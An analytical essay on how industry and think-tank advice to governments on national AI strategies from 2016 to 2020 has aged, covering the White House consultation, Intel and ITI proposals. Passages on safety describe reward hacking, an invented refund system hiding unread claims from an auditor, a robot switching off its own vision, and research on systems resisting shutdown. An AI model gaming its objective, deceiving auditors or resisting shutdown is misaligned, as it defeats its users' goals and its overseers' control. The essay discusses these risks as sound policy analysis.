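# How well industry-authored national AI strategy recommendations from 2016 to 2020 have aged

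## Who wrote the AI strategies of 2016 to 2020, and how to judge them

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets goals, spending or rules for artificial intelligence across a country. Canada published the first in March 2017, and dozens of governments followed within four years. As officials drafted these strategies, technology companies and their trade associations advised them on what to include. An industry-authored recommendation is advice on national AI policy from a company, a trade association or a body led by company executives. Some of these recommendations came with confident forecasts for 2020, 2025 or 2030. By December 2026, enough has happened to check a good deal of the advice.

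### Why governments began to write strategies

Deep learning software, made of many layers of simple connected units, learns tasks such as recognizing a face or a spoken word from examples rather than from hand-written rules. It improved quickly in the first half of the 2010s, and companies invested heavily in it. Bareis and Katzenbach, in *Global AI race*, name that progress and the rush of business interest as the background to the strategy papers governments began releasing in 2016.

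The progress became visible to politicians in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that is harder for computers than chess. According to Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI*, as recently as 2014 such dominance was expected to be another decade away.

*Assessing South Korea's AI Ecosystem*, a study from Georgetown University's CSET, reports that the South Korean government announced 1 trillion won ($863 million) of AI investment two days after the match, and that President Park Geun-hye credited the "AlphaGo shock" with waking the country up. The match probably sped up an existing plan, since officials could hardly have prepared a program of that size in two days. Large companies were involved from the start, with Samsung, LG Electronics and Naver due to take part in a new public-private research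 center.

China's cabinet, the State Council, published its plan in July 2017, two months after AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's best Go player. The evidence for a link is thin. Quartz relays a New York Times interview with two unnamed professors who had advised the government and who said that AlphaGo's victories played a role. The plan said China would catch up with the leading countries by 2020 and lead the world by 2030. American coverage included Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017). After that, each government had the others' plans to worry about. *Analyzing artificial intelligence plans in 34 countries*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, attributes the acceleration in national AI planning to a belief that a country needs dominance in AI for its economy, its military and its standing against competitors.

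*Building an AI World* (Dutton, 2018), a survey for the Canadian research charity CIFAR, counted 18 national AI strategies in November 2018. Its second edition (Kung, 2020) counted 28 in January 2020. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* listed 32 as of December 2020, with another 22 in development. These totals leave out general digital or innovation plans in which AI is one topic among several.

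Funding for the strategies is harder to establish. In Stanford HAI's list, France committed €1.5 billion up to 2022, Germany €3 billion up to 2025, and Estonia €10 million. The funding entries for the United States, China and Russia are blank because their strategies and budgets were separate documents. American civilian agencies alone had about $1.1 billion for AI research in 2020, by Stanford HAI's figures. Of the 16 strategies that Kung added between the two editions, only eight named a sum for even part of what they contained. A company could therefore get its recommendation into a national strategy without the government funding it.

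### Who held the pen

Industry's share in writing these texts ranged from none to nearly all. It was close to none in France, where Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, led the report behind the national strategy and wrote it with officials and public-sector scientists. Elsewhere, companies took part in at least five ways.

The simplest case is a paper that a company writes and publishes on its own, as Intel (2019) did with its plan for an American AI strategy. Nobody in government had asked for the plan, and nobody had to read it. The company's interest is also easy to see. Fortune (2019) remarked that Intel, a chipmaker, had much to gain from a national AI strategy.

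The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, released a set of AI policy principles on behalf of its members on October 24, 2017. Inside Privacy's *Information Technology Industry Council Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles* lists Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, Intel and Microsoft among those members. The companies accepted a duty to design safe systems and reduce harmful bias, and they asked governments to use caution before adopting "new laws, regulations, or taxes." This is a case for self-regulation, in which companies set and check their own rules without a legal duty to do so. Associations Now (2017) quoted a critic who found that arrangement "far from ideal." A text that six such companies can all agree to also tends to leave out anything one of them objects to.

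A reply to a government consultation has more official standing because officials asked for it. In the United States, the government uses a request for information to collect written public comments before officials draft a policy. The White House issued one in June 2016, ahead of its October report on AI, and received 161 replies. Another followed in September 2018, when the government was updating its research plan, and ITI's *Comment on the Request for Information* (2018) is a typical reply. It asked for more research money, open government data, voluntary standards and more partnerships between government and business. It also held up the Canadian, French and European plans as examples for the United States.

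Much of this writing is recycled. The sentence about caution before new laws, regulations or taxes appears in ITI's 2017 principles and, almost word for word, in its 2018 reply. The 2018 reply and Intel's 2019 paper both recommend research on cyber-defense, data analytics, fraud detection, robotics and human augmentation, in that order. Intel belongs to ITI, so the overlap is not improper, but agreement among several documents may reflect a single opinion rather than a broad industry view.

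Companies also sit on official expert groups. In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on AI. Breton (2022), in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*, gave its final make-up as 23 members from industry, 17 from academia and 10 from civil society and public bodies, which made industry the largest bloc but not a majority. Its influence is disputed. In AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, Ursula Pachl, a consumer advocate in the group, recounts that the head of the lobby association Digitaleurope got the term "red lines" taken out of the ethics guidelines; the head of Digitaleurope declined to comment. But many members of the group were disappointed by the Commission's own White Paper of February 2020, and Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* repeats the complaint that the Commission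 had mostly ignored their detailed proposals. The Commission describes the recommendations as "resources for policymaking initiatives". Industry members may therefore have won arguments within the group without having much effect on Commission policy.

Finally, a company may write the strategy itself at a government's request, as the state-controlled bank Sberbank did when it drafted Russia's 2019 strategy. In a milder case, according to Kung, Sri Lanka's national association of software companies developed a draft AI policy framework with a government agency and a ministry, and released it for public comment in June 2019.

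Even when a strategy names its author, readers cannot always tell whose interest a passage serves. *Strategic AI Governance* (Tjondronegoro, 2024) summarizes Radu's comparison of 12 national strategies from 2016 to 2019. Governments in that sample wanted a large AI industry for their own reasons, which made it hard to separate policies in the public interest from policies that served companies' market dominance.

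### The kinds of AI the authors had in mind

Most of these documents are about narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task or a small set of tasks. ACT | The App Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), from another trade group, gives image analysis and voice recognition as examples. AlphaGo was also narrow, since it played Go at a superhuman level but could do nothing else. General AI, or AGI, is a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. No such system existed in 2016, and neither did general-purpose models like those behind today's chatbots. A general-purpose model is a single trained model that can do many different tasks, and neither "narrow" nor "general" describes it well.

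Software that can only handle an airline's refund claims is narrow AI. A general AI could also learn the work of the airline's lawyers, schedulers and accountants, and do each job about as well as they do.

Suppose the airline trains its refund software to maximize the number of claims it closes per hour, and the software begins to close claims without checking them. The score goes up and the passengers get nothing. This is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated objective in a way that defeats the objective's purpose. Misalignment is the broader term for any AI system that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. It would cover the refund software, which pursues closed claims when the airline wanted settled ones, as well as a far more capable system that hid the unread claims from an auditor to keep its score. In misuse, the software works as it should, but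 someone uses it to do harm, such as a dishonest clerk who steals card numbers with it.

The refund example doesn't require general AI, so an author who expected only narrow systems for decades still had some reason to mention reward hacking. That author had much less reason to fear it, because software that handles only refunds can do limited damage.

### Three questions to ask of a recommendation

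A recommendation can do well in one respect and badly in another, so a single grade for each document is not enough. We need to judge separately whether the forecast was right, whether a government adopted the recommendation (by enacting it in law, ordering it or funding it), and whether it proved worth adopting.

An accurate forecast, adoption by the government and a good result don't always go together, as an invented example shows. In 2018 a trucking association tells a government that driverless trucks will carry most freight by 2025, and asks for public money to retrain drivers as mechanics. The government pays. In 2025 people still drive nearly all the trucks, so the forecast was wrong. But the government did adopt the recommendation, and it may have been a good one. If the country turns out to be short of mechanics, the retrained drivers earn more than before. If the courses had instead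 taught them to service a model of driverless truck that was never built, the same forecast and the same decision would have wasted the money.

If the labor ministry had put the courses in its budget a year before the association wrote to ask for them, the letter changed nothing, though an outside observer would still see a letter followed by a matching program. The association may even have known the courses were coming and asked for them anyway, which is an easy way to have a victory to report to members.

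The American research plan illustrates this difficulty. ITI asked for more public-private partnerships in October 2018. The June 2019 plan kept most of the 2016 version and added an eighth strategy, on expanding public-private partnerships. NSCAI's *Trends in Responses to the RFI* (2020), a staff summary from the files of the National Security Commission on AI, says officials considered the replies before issuing the update. That is some evidence of influence, but the White House had hosted company representatives at an AI summit in May 2018, where its technology adviser was already praising the combined strengths of government, industry and academia. An administration with those views might well have added the eighth strategy without ITI's letter.

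The evidence is better where a government commissions advice and then copies it. Before Britain wrote its strategy, ministers asked the computer scientist Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti, a former vice president at IBM Watson, to review the country's AI industry. Dutton reports that many of their 18 recommendations were in the final strategy six months later. Even here, ministers may have wanted some of the 18 before the review.

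Global Government Forum's *National AI strategies more “aspirational than practical”, report finds* (2020) summarizes a Brookings study of 34 national plans, which found that they generally did not state who would carry them out, by when, or how anyone would measure success. When a program has no target, judging its worth requires looking at what happened afterwards and roughly estimating what would have happened without it.

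### Hindsight, and papers written to persuade

Readers in 2026 know how the technology turned out, and this hindsight makes the outcome seem more predictable than it was. It is fairer to compare these documents with what other people concluded from the same evidence at the time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, answered the same White House consultation in 2016 as the companies did. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* shows that safety had its own workshop that June, so anyone could have raised the subject. AlphaGo had also reached a milestone some eight years early in March 2016, which gave everyone who wrote about AI policy afterwards a reason to be less confident in any timetable, including the slow ones.

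The other limit is that lobbying papers are not written as forecasts. Explaining why ITI had published its principles, its president, Dean Garfield, said the industry's ability to innovate would be "affected by how society perceives it," according to MacRumors' *Industry Group Representing Apple and Google Releases AI Policy Principles*. The same document contained a projection that AI could add as much as $13 trillion to the world economy by 2025, according to 9to5Mac's *Council representing Apple & other tech companies says AI could add $13T*. ITI had taken the figure from others and used it to argue for government investment. Nobody at ITI was risking their reputation on it as a professional forecaster would. Government strategies were no more careful, and Bareis and Katzenbach complain that they had "grandiose ambitions" but said little about how to reach them.

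It is still reasonable to check the number, because companies offered such figures to officials who had money to allocate, and those officials were entitled to take them at face value. But a reader can't confidently infer why a lobbying paper left out a risk. The company's staff may have thought the risk remote, or they may have preferred that officials not think about it. Telling which requires other evidence, such as what the company's researchers were publishing that year.

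## 2016: the White House consultation and the view that general AI was decades away

In the summer of 2016 the White House invited anyone to answer the same set of questions, one of which was about safety and control. The replies show which companies discussed safety, which dismissed it and which skipped the question.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, opened its consultation on May 3 by announcing a series of public workshops and a working group of officials. Five workshops ran between May 24 and July 7, and more than 2,000 people attended in person. Carnegie Mellon University co-hosted the one on safety and control, in Pittsburgh on June 28. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, spoke there. Several speakers referred to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper he had published that month with researchers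 at Google and elsewhere.

The paper describes five ways an imaginary cleaning robot could go wrong. If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may switch off its own vision, which is called reward hacking. It may knock over a vase because that is quicker. It may throw out a stray cellphone because nobody has time to check every item. It may try a wet mop on an electrical outlet to see what happens, or use habits from a factory floor in an office, where they are dangerous. As with the refund software, none of these failures requires general AI.

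OSTP's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) appeared in print on June 27 and gave people until July 22 to reply in no more than 2,000 words. On September 6 the White House (2016) released the 161 replies, which came from individuals, academics, nonprofits and companies. (A similar request for the 2025 AI Action Plan drew 10,068, according to NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research.) OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the file of replies, ranges from a careful brief by the American College of Radiology to a comment from a man welcoming his new overlords. It includes one company's reply twice, so 161 probably slightly overstates the number of respondents.

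### What the replies said about safety

Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce's technology center wrote that fears of "rogue AI" rest on the mistaken assumption that a machine can become sentient and acquire a will of its own. The Chamber represents more than three million businesses. Day thought existing laws already covered AI well, but he supported public money for basic research into safety and bias. Two think tanks took a similar view. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center advised officials to stop talking about doomsday scenarios. Castro and New (2016) warned against "unfounded alarmist narratives" in *Comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*, written for the Center for Data Innovation.

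The Chamber's argument doesn't work. The cleaning robot switches off its own vision because its score was badly chosen, and it has no will or consciousness, so a reader could think conscious machines were nonsense and still worry about that robot.

Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm that works for the government, took both positions in one letter. Its staff complained of "hysteria" about killer robots. A few paragraphs later they warned that systems without proper controls may teach themselves bad behavior if it helps them reach a goal that is too narrow, which is a fair description of reward hacking. They also suggested that AI research should need approval, as medical research on human subjects does. That was much stricter than the Chamber would have liked.

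Other companies did not address the question. The chipmaker NVIDIA covered seven of the eleven topics on the list but not safety. Facebook described its products and asked for light regulation.

X, the research company formerly called Google X and owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, was more specific. Its reply listed all five problems from the cleaning-robot paper, including reward hacking, and endorsed them as the right technical challenges to keep in mind. By then its test cars had driven themselves more than 1.7 million miles on public roads, so how a machine handles situations its training did not cover was an everyday concern there.

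Ian Goodfellow wrote for OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory less than a year old, that over the very long term people would need to build systems that understand their users' values and act on them. He wrote that public funding could start that research before serious problems occurred. His near-term concern was security. An attacker can alter a photo of a stop sign so slightly that no person notices, yet a machine reads it as a yield sign. Goodfellow asked the government to find out where it already depended on software that could fail like this, such as in military self-driving vehicles.

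Boeing's reply is the oddest of the set and in places the best. It discusses brain implants for pilots and proposes teaching general AI to "like" humanity. It also draws on a 2010 accident in which a Fire Scout, a military drone helicopter, strayed out of control over Washington after its built-in safeguards failed. Boeing's answer was separate hardware that monitors the flight controls and takes over when the software goes wrong. Manuel Beltran, who wrote the reply, argued that nobody can prove a learning system will never do something wrong. Testers can only estimate how often it will, so he thought the state should license such systems the way it licenses drivers. He wrote that general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences" and thought it only prudent to develop controls for it.

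DeepMind's reply is the most instructive. In it, the company discusses ethics courses, data security and a treaty against autonomous weapons, and calls AI a tool that people will "design, control and direct." It does not mention research on keeping control of advanced systems, though it was doing that research. In another reply in OSTP's file, Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford cites a 2016 paper by a DeepMind researcher and a researcher at the institute on how to build a system that doesn't resist being switched off. Bostrom also named two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, among the experts who shared long-term concerns about AI. The omission therefore can't be explained by ignorance, but the company may have judged the topic too remote for a policy letter, or too awkward. Either way, the letter was a poor guide to what DeepMind's own people thought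 worth working on.

Academics were also divided. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the largest scientific society in the field, told the White House that most AI researchers were skeptical of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. But it called safety research urgent and asked the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could keep up. In MIRI's submission, Andrew Critch complained that machine-learning researchers tended to build something and see what happened. He thought this was fine for the time being but the wrong way to approach a machine smarter than its makers. Bostrom's institute requested funding for four research topics it called "shovel ready," including reward hacking.

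Respondents disagreed much less about regulation. Bostrom's institute, the respondent most associated with fear of superintelligence, called regulation based on that fear "extremely premature and undesirable." X wanted a chance to show that it could protect privacy and dignity before anyone wrote detailed rules. Exceptions included Boeing's proposal for licenses and a submission from Kentaro Toyama of the University of Michigan, who wanted licenses and government oversight for the riskiest systems and predicted that industry would fight the idea "tooth and nail."

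### Two forecasts, and how they became official

The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, published the government's own view on October 12, 2016, in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. One of its subcommittees, co-chaired by Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer, developed the report.

In the report's covering letter, John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, called it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's broad intelligence within the next 20 years. In the main text, the council reported a consensus in the "private-sector expert community" that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades," and its Committee on Technology agreed.

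The first forecast is bolder because it has a date. Its 20 years run to 2036, so it is still open, but it fits badly with the evidence in the report. A footnote to the consensus gives a range of expert opinion on the arrival date, from 2030 to centuries away, and a survey that the council cites elsewhere found that half of AI researchers gave general AI at least an even chance by 2040. An even chance by 2040 is hard to reconcile with calling arrival by 2036 very unlikely, unless nearly all of that chance falls in the last four years. The footnote's reason for caution is that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, and it took 40 years. A long record of excessive optimism justifies a later forecast, but not much confidence in the new date.

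The view that general AI was decades away was held outside government before two senior officials signed their names to it. Researchers at the workshops told officials that they saw no clear path to general AI, and the written replies were similar. AAAI was skeptical, and the Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group on AI called superintelligence decades away and perhaps unreachable. DeepMind expected it to be several decades before AI could take in the social and cultural context that people rely on. The subcommittee described these views as a consensus without citing a source, and the Committee on Technology agreed. The letter from Holdren and Smith on the first page left out the attribution and added a number to the forecast. A reader who stopped there would have taken the forecast for the government's own finding.

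Two things complicate the claim that industry captured official opinion. First, the council seems to have used "private-sector" to mean anyone outside the federal government, since it also applied the term to the workshops' co-hosts, which were universities and scientific bodies. Professors shared the consensus as much as companies did. Second, officials had probably made up their minds before the responses arrived. Hagemann's submission quotes Felten as saying in the original May announcement, weeks before anyone had replied, that AI was nothing like "the general, adaptable intelligence that humans exhibit." The consultation confirmed what the White House already believed and gave it outside opinion to cite.

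The advice against regulation went through the same process. The National Science and Technology Council reported a "general consensus" among commenters that broad regulation of AI was inadvisable for now, and started from the position that agencies should adapt existing rules. It based its report of a consensus on a summary that Felten and his colleague Terah Lyons had written themselves.

### The 23 recommendations

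Most of the council's recommendations are modest. Four concern the use of AI in public services and the release of government data. Five cover technical expertise in the agencies and rules for self-driving cars, drones and air traffic. Three would have the government track progress at home and abroad. Three more cover research, the supply of trained workers, and a later report on jobs, to which the council left most of the argument about wages. Four deal with fairness, the teaching of ethics, and safety engineering, and the last four with foreign relations, cybersecurity and weapons.

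Companies had reason to be pleased with the council's recommendations, which included a "steady increase" in federal and private research spending, open government data for training AI, and no new law for AI as such. The council addressed only one recommendation to industry by name, asking companies to keep the government informed of their general progress. Its firmest language was about the government's own conduct. It said agencies that use AI to make important decisions about individuals should take extra care to check that the AI is effective and fair, and should hold states to similar standards when the agencies pay for such systems.

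The discussion of safety in the main text is much better than this list would suggest. The council reproduced the five cleaning-robot problems almost in full and wrote that a system "cannot and should not be deployed" unless its makers have good grounds for thinking it safe. From October 2016, anybody drafting advice for Washington could find reward hacking explained in a White House report. In the recommendation that followed, the nineteenth, the council asked AI professionals, safety professionals and their societies to work together toward "a mature field of AI safety engineering," but it assigned no agency a task and mentioned no money.

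### "Almost exactly the same policies"

The council fairly described the worry about superintelligence, in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one still, until people lose control of events or die out. It concluded that this worry should have little effect on current policy, and that in the near to medium term the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not the fears are justified. It said the best way to prepare for speculative dangers was to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems already in view, and to invest in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

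This reasoning is better than it may look in 2026. If the best policy is the same whether or not superintelligence is a real danger, officials don't need to estimate the probability of that danger, and the government can act without settling a dispute that the experts haven't settled either. There were good reasons to think the best policies did coincide. Engineers who learn to stop a cleaning robot from blinding itself have learned something about stopping a far more capable system from cheating on its score. An agency that hires machine-learning experts to regulate cars will still have them when less familiar systems arrive. And a law about general AI written in 2016 would have governed a machine that nobody could describe. MIRI, which had more cause to object than almost anyone, quoted the whole passage and called the report's conclusions "very promising."

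The argument assumes there is time to respond. President Obama stated this assumption in a *Wired* interview that MIRI also quoted. He said that if the benchmarks showed general intelligence coming over three or five decades, later generations would "be able to see it coming and figure it out." But if the warning is short, or the remedy is slow to develop, the two worlds call for different policies well before the danger arrives. Four policies that later became part of the debate make a reasonable test, and their costs in 2016 can be roughly guessed.

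The council was close to right about a duty to test AI systems before release. A broad duty would have been expensive and clumsy. The council admitted that it could draw no clear line between AI and other software, so the law might have covered spam filters. Engine, a group that represents start-ups, cited a count by the firm Venture Scanner of 499 American AI companies, 415 of them start-ups. If each had spent $100,000 a year on outside testing, which is only a guess, the total would have been about $50 million, a little over 1 percent of the $4.2 billion in venture capital behind them. Delay would probably have hurt them more than the fee. A narrow duty, covering only systems able to do many different jobs, would have cost almost nothing in 2016 because no such systems existed. It would have achieved little then beyond giving somebody in government a few years' practice at writing the tests.

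The second is reporting of large training runs. Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison made a related proposal at the time. He suggested that the government could detect powerful hidden AI systems by their use of energy, chips and network capacity, and called for research on how to do it. Requiring companies to declare their biggest training runs would have taken a form, a threshold, a small office costing perhaps a few million dollars a year, and probably an act of Congress, which would have been the hard part. The council preferred voluntary updates. Little was lost at that point, because commercial laboratories published most of what they found, but the council noted that competition might push them toward secrecy. A reporting rule is most useful once companies have become secretive, and by then they have a reason to resist it.

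The third is the security of trained models, where the best policy differs between the two worlds. If powerful AI is never going to be dangerous, it is best to give trained models away, as several respondents wanted. Booz Allen recommended open source by default, and Michael Covington, a retired University of Georgia researcher, praised Google for releasing Parsey McParseface, a program that analyzes English grammar, free and with its data. If powerful AI may one day be dangerous, some models will have to stay locked up, and a thief who copies one can use it without any of its maker's safeguards. Locking up a few models in 2016 would have taken little more than ordinary computer security. Locking them all up would have harmed universities and start-ups for no gain, because models like a grammar parser weren't dangerous. The sensible step was to say in advance what sort of model would be too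 risky to give away. The council's cybersecurity recommendation calls for AI systems that can withstand intelligent adversaries, but doesn't address that question.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, asked in its submission for at least 5 percent of AI funding to go to robustness, interpretability, safety and alignment, the work of preventing misalignment. Federal agencies were spending about $1.2 billion on AI research in 2016, so 5 percent would have been about $60 million a year. Much of that research would have been useful even if fears of misalignment were groundless, because ordinary products also need to be reliable. Some of it, such as work on supervising systems that outperform their supervisors, would have been wasted in that case, but the spending would still have been inexpensive insurance.

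The "same policies" claim is true only if the government pays for research on managing longer-term capabilities whether general AI is near or decades away. The council's argument includes that research, so the council could fairly have replied that it had already agreed, but none of the 23 recommendations calls for funding it. The thirteenth is to favor basic and long-term AI research, with no mention of safety. Officials left the choice of research topics to the companion federal research plan, which did not guarantee funding.

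The delay mattered, judging by the council's own figures. Researchers had told officials that major advances in computer science take 15 years or more to get from the laboratory to industrial maturity. If safety methods take as long, work on them had to begin by 2025 to be ready for general AI in 2040, and by 2015 to be ready for 2030, the earliest date in the council's footnote.

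## 2017 to 2019: what American technology companies asked government to do

In 2016, companies answered questions from the White House about AI. Over the next three years, several wrote their own lists of recommendations. The most complete was the chipmaker Intel's *Recommendations for the U.S. National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2019, a month after an executive order on AI that some people in the industry thought lacked substance.

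### An executive order without new money

President Trump signed the executive order on AI on February 11, 2019. According to the National Law Review's *New Executive Order on Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, it told agencies that perform or fund research to prioritize AI when drafting future budgets. It provided no new money, and the Associated Press (2019) reported that the administration was leaving funding to Congress. The same week, Cornillie's *Trump Issues an American AI Initiative That's Short on Details, Funding* quoted Amir Husain, head of the AI developer SparkCognition, asking, "What exactly is the strategy?" Vanian's *Trump's Artificial Intelligence Initiative Needs to Show Us the Money* (2019) also complained that the order lacked specifics about American workers.

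Some of this criticism was unfair, since a president can't appropriate money by executive order. But Trump could have named a sum he would request from Congress, or told agencies to reserve part of their existing budgets.

Intel called the order an important first step and urged the United States to "bet big on AI." It said a proper strategy would earmark funds, set clear goals and hold somebody accountable for meeting them. Lashinsky and Vanian (2019), in *Intel's A.I. Plan Vs. Donald Trump's*, judged Intel's 13-page plan "a cut above" the White House version because it specified where the money should go. Intel cited South Korea's spending pledge but didn't say how much the United States should spend.

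### Intel's four pillars

Intel grouped its recommendations under four "pillars": research and innovation, jobs, data, and law.

Intel wanted more research funding for the National Science Foundation, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (the federal measurement agency) and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Some of the first money would pay for a study of where to spend the rest. The study was a prudent idea, but it also let Intel avoid choosing priorities itself. Its list of promising areas included health care, fraud detection, robotics and climate change, and few federal AI grants would fall outside it.

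The most ambitious item under this pillar is government use of AI. Intel used "mandate" in the heading but the weaker "enable" in the explanation, where it said policy should let federal, state and local governments buy and deploy AI throughout their work. An actual mandate would be a poor way to find good uses, because agencies would have to buy AI whether or not it helped. For sensitive uses, Intel wanted safeguards: explanations of decisions, less bias, and redress for people whom a system harms. In the same list it asked for "appropriately narrow export controls." Export controls don't protect people harmed by government AI, but they limit what companies may sell abroad, which matters a good deal to a chipmaker with large sales in China.

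Intel also wanted ethical guidelines for the government's own AI, research into ways of encouraging private companies to adopt it, public education, and international standards for data.

Intel's jobs pillar is more generous than anything the other companies proposed. Intel wanted schools to spend less time on memorization and more on critical thinking, starting in early childhood. It also wanted scholarships for AI-related subjects, some aimed at women and minorities, and retraining through community colleges. For people who lost work, it suggested unemployment benefits where AI had "directly replaced or reduced" a job, and larger federal grants to states for cash and food aid. It also proposed studying a national service program, possibly modeled on the Works Progress Administration, the New Deal agency that hired unemployed people for public projects.

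The unemployment proposal would be hard to administer because officials would have to decide why a worker lost a job. A bank that closes a branch, for example, may be reacting to its own chatbot, a cheaper rival or a bad year. The Labor Department already made similar judgments under a federal program for workers displaced by imports. Intel admitted that more studies were needed on whether existing benefits were enough.

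Intel also asked the government to fund and support the National Security Commission on AI, a public-private body that Congress had recently created. It proposed 12 topics for the commission, including competitiveness, bias, the investment climate and consumer impact. The list omits defense and safety, which is surprising for a national security commission.

The main request on data was a comprehensive federal privacy law. Companies had long relied on "notice and choice," in which a firm publishes a policy and people decide whether to accept it. Intel thought this outdated because so many devices collect data without their users' knowledge. It preferred to put duties on whoever holds the data, limit what they may do with it, and strengthen the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency. Data about soil or machinery would face lighter rules than data about people. Intel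 had already published a draft privacy law for comment in November 2018.

The other requests would increase the supply of data. Intel asked for government data in machine-readable form, tax or other incentives for companies to share theirs, common data formats, no tariffs on data crossing borders, and reliable labeled datasets that anyone could use to test a system for bias. It also wanted research on training AI without exposing personal records. In federated learning, for example, a model learns from data on many phones or hospital computers without anyone copying the data to a central store. Last, Intel said lawmakers should extend existing anti-discrimination statutes to digital platforms.

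The legal pillar has three items. Intel wanted government to regulate "broad objectives or uses" of AI rather than specific algorithms. For example, a law against refusing loans because of race applies whatever software a bank runs, while a ban on one type of algorithm leaves the bank free to discriminate with another. Intel's argument is stronger for narrow AI, because whoever builds credit-scoring software knows what it is for. It is weaker for a general-purpose model, which a developer sells without knowing what most customers will do with it. If such a model can help someone do something dangerous, a rule on uses applies to the customer only after the developer has supplied the model.

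Intel also asked for a review of laws that stop machines from doing a task on their own, to see whether the restrictions were still justified. It had a commercial interest in laws requiring a human driver because it had bought Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, in 2017. Its third request was to protect intellectual property by keeping governments from demanding source code, algorithms or encryption keys as a condition of doing business. Intel wanted the United States to use trade agreements and diplomacy to prevent such demands. It seems to have had foreign governments in mind, but it made no exception for American regulators who needed to inspect a system.

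### How Intel's advice had changed

Seventeen months earlier, Intel had been friendlier to regulators. Its white paper *Artificial Intelligence: The Public Policy Opportunity*, addressed to governments in general, said that "oversight by regulators will be essential for society to trust AI" (Intel, 2017). It recommended that companies using AI be able to show regulators that they had the right processes and staff, and that governments decide which uses required an explanation of the algorithm. Intel acknowledged that it could be impossible to work out how some algorithms, with hundreds of millions of adjustable parameters, reached a result.

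Intel's chief executive wrote the editorial *The U.S. Needs a National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (Krzanich, 2018) for the day of the White House AI summit that May. Brian Krzanich's two priorities were federal research money and access to government data, and he said he was not calling for "a swarm of new laws and regulations." He wanted government and industry to understand concerns about privacy, ethics and jobs better before anyone regulated. He also credited the European Union with deliberately avoiding regulation, a description that became hard to defend once the EU passed its AI Act in 2024.

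By 2019 Intel had become warier of rules about AI but more willing to support rules about data. It had replaced the sentence about essential oversight with the familiar caution about new laws, regulations and taxes, adding "controls" to the list. It kept explainability only as a safeguard for sensitive government uses. It was more specific about privacy, and its proposed help for displaced workers had grown from retraining and job incentives to benefits and national service.

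It is difficult to tell whether Intel had changed its mind or was only addressing a different audience. The 2017 paper was for governments everywhere, some of which favored regulation. The 2019 paper was for an administration that didn't, and opening with the need for oversight would probably have lost its support. Intel also took a new, competitive tone in 2019, warning that the United States could fall behind countries that already had strategies, whereas in 2017 it had wanted flagship projects on cancer, food and climate.

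### What the others asked for

Intel's requests were mostly standard for the industry. ITI's principles of October 2017 had already covered public research money, flexible rules, protection for source code and more partnerships. According to Nextgov's *Tech Industry Group Releases Artificial Intelligence Policy Guide* (2017), IBM, Microsoft, AMD and NCR issued accompanying statements. The Inside Privacy summary also lists a request that lawmakers fit any rule to the particular application, because a single rule for all AI would suit no application well.

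A year later, NITRD held a consultation on the government's research plan from September 26 to October 26, 2018. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI, 2018) used it to make more specific requests, including quarterly meetings between officials and companies and funding commitments with timelines. It also asked for a national privacy law, but for a different reason than Intel. California had passed its own law, and ITI feared that other states might follow with conflicting rules. A federal law that overrode state laws would protect companies from those conflicts as well as protecting the public.

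ITI's most unusual idea was to let Americans agree to share data for AI research through services they already used, such as Medicare, Social Security and tax payments. ITI specified meaningful consent, but someone applying for Medicare at 65 may not feel free to refuse a request that comes with the form.

ITI wanted industry to lead on standards and companies to attest to their own compliance, with mandatory requirements limited to matters such as public safety. But it also said that standards should not replace the writing or updating of national laws on AI, which suggests it did not oppose all AI legislation.

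Microsoft (2018) wanted each agency's budget to match its stated AI goals, and asked for shared datasets and testing environments that small firms could use. It suggested prize contests like DARPA's Grand Challenge for driverless vehicles, urged agencies to adopt AI early, and wanted long-running studies of how workers of different ages learn new skills. It also called research on preventing malicious uses of AI increasingly urgent, a topic most of the other lists leave out.

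Microsoft favored ex-post regulation, in which authorities act after a company breaks a rule or causes harm instead of approving products beforehand. It credited this approach with America's lead in digital technology. The approach suits harms that people can see and repair. If a hiring tool rejects qualified women, a court can order compensation and the employer can replace the tool. The approach works much less well for irreversible failures, which Microsoft didn't discuss.

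Amazon Web Services wanted a clearer government plan for acquiring AI research tools, and privacy policy that did not hamper that research. Its letter, in NITRD's *Update to the 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2018), called commercial cloud services, of which Amazon was then the largest seller, "essential" for sharing data and working with large datasets.

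NSCAI staff reviewed the replies and found that the most consistent themes included partnerships between government and business and the removal of bias from data. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *US Chamber Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles*, from September 2019, repeats much of the regulatory advice: use existing law first, regulate by sector, and match the rule to the risk.

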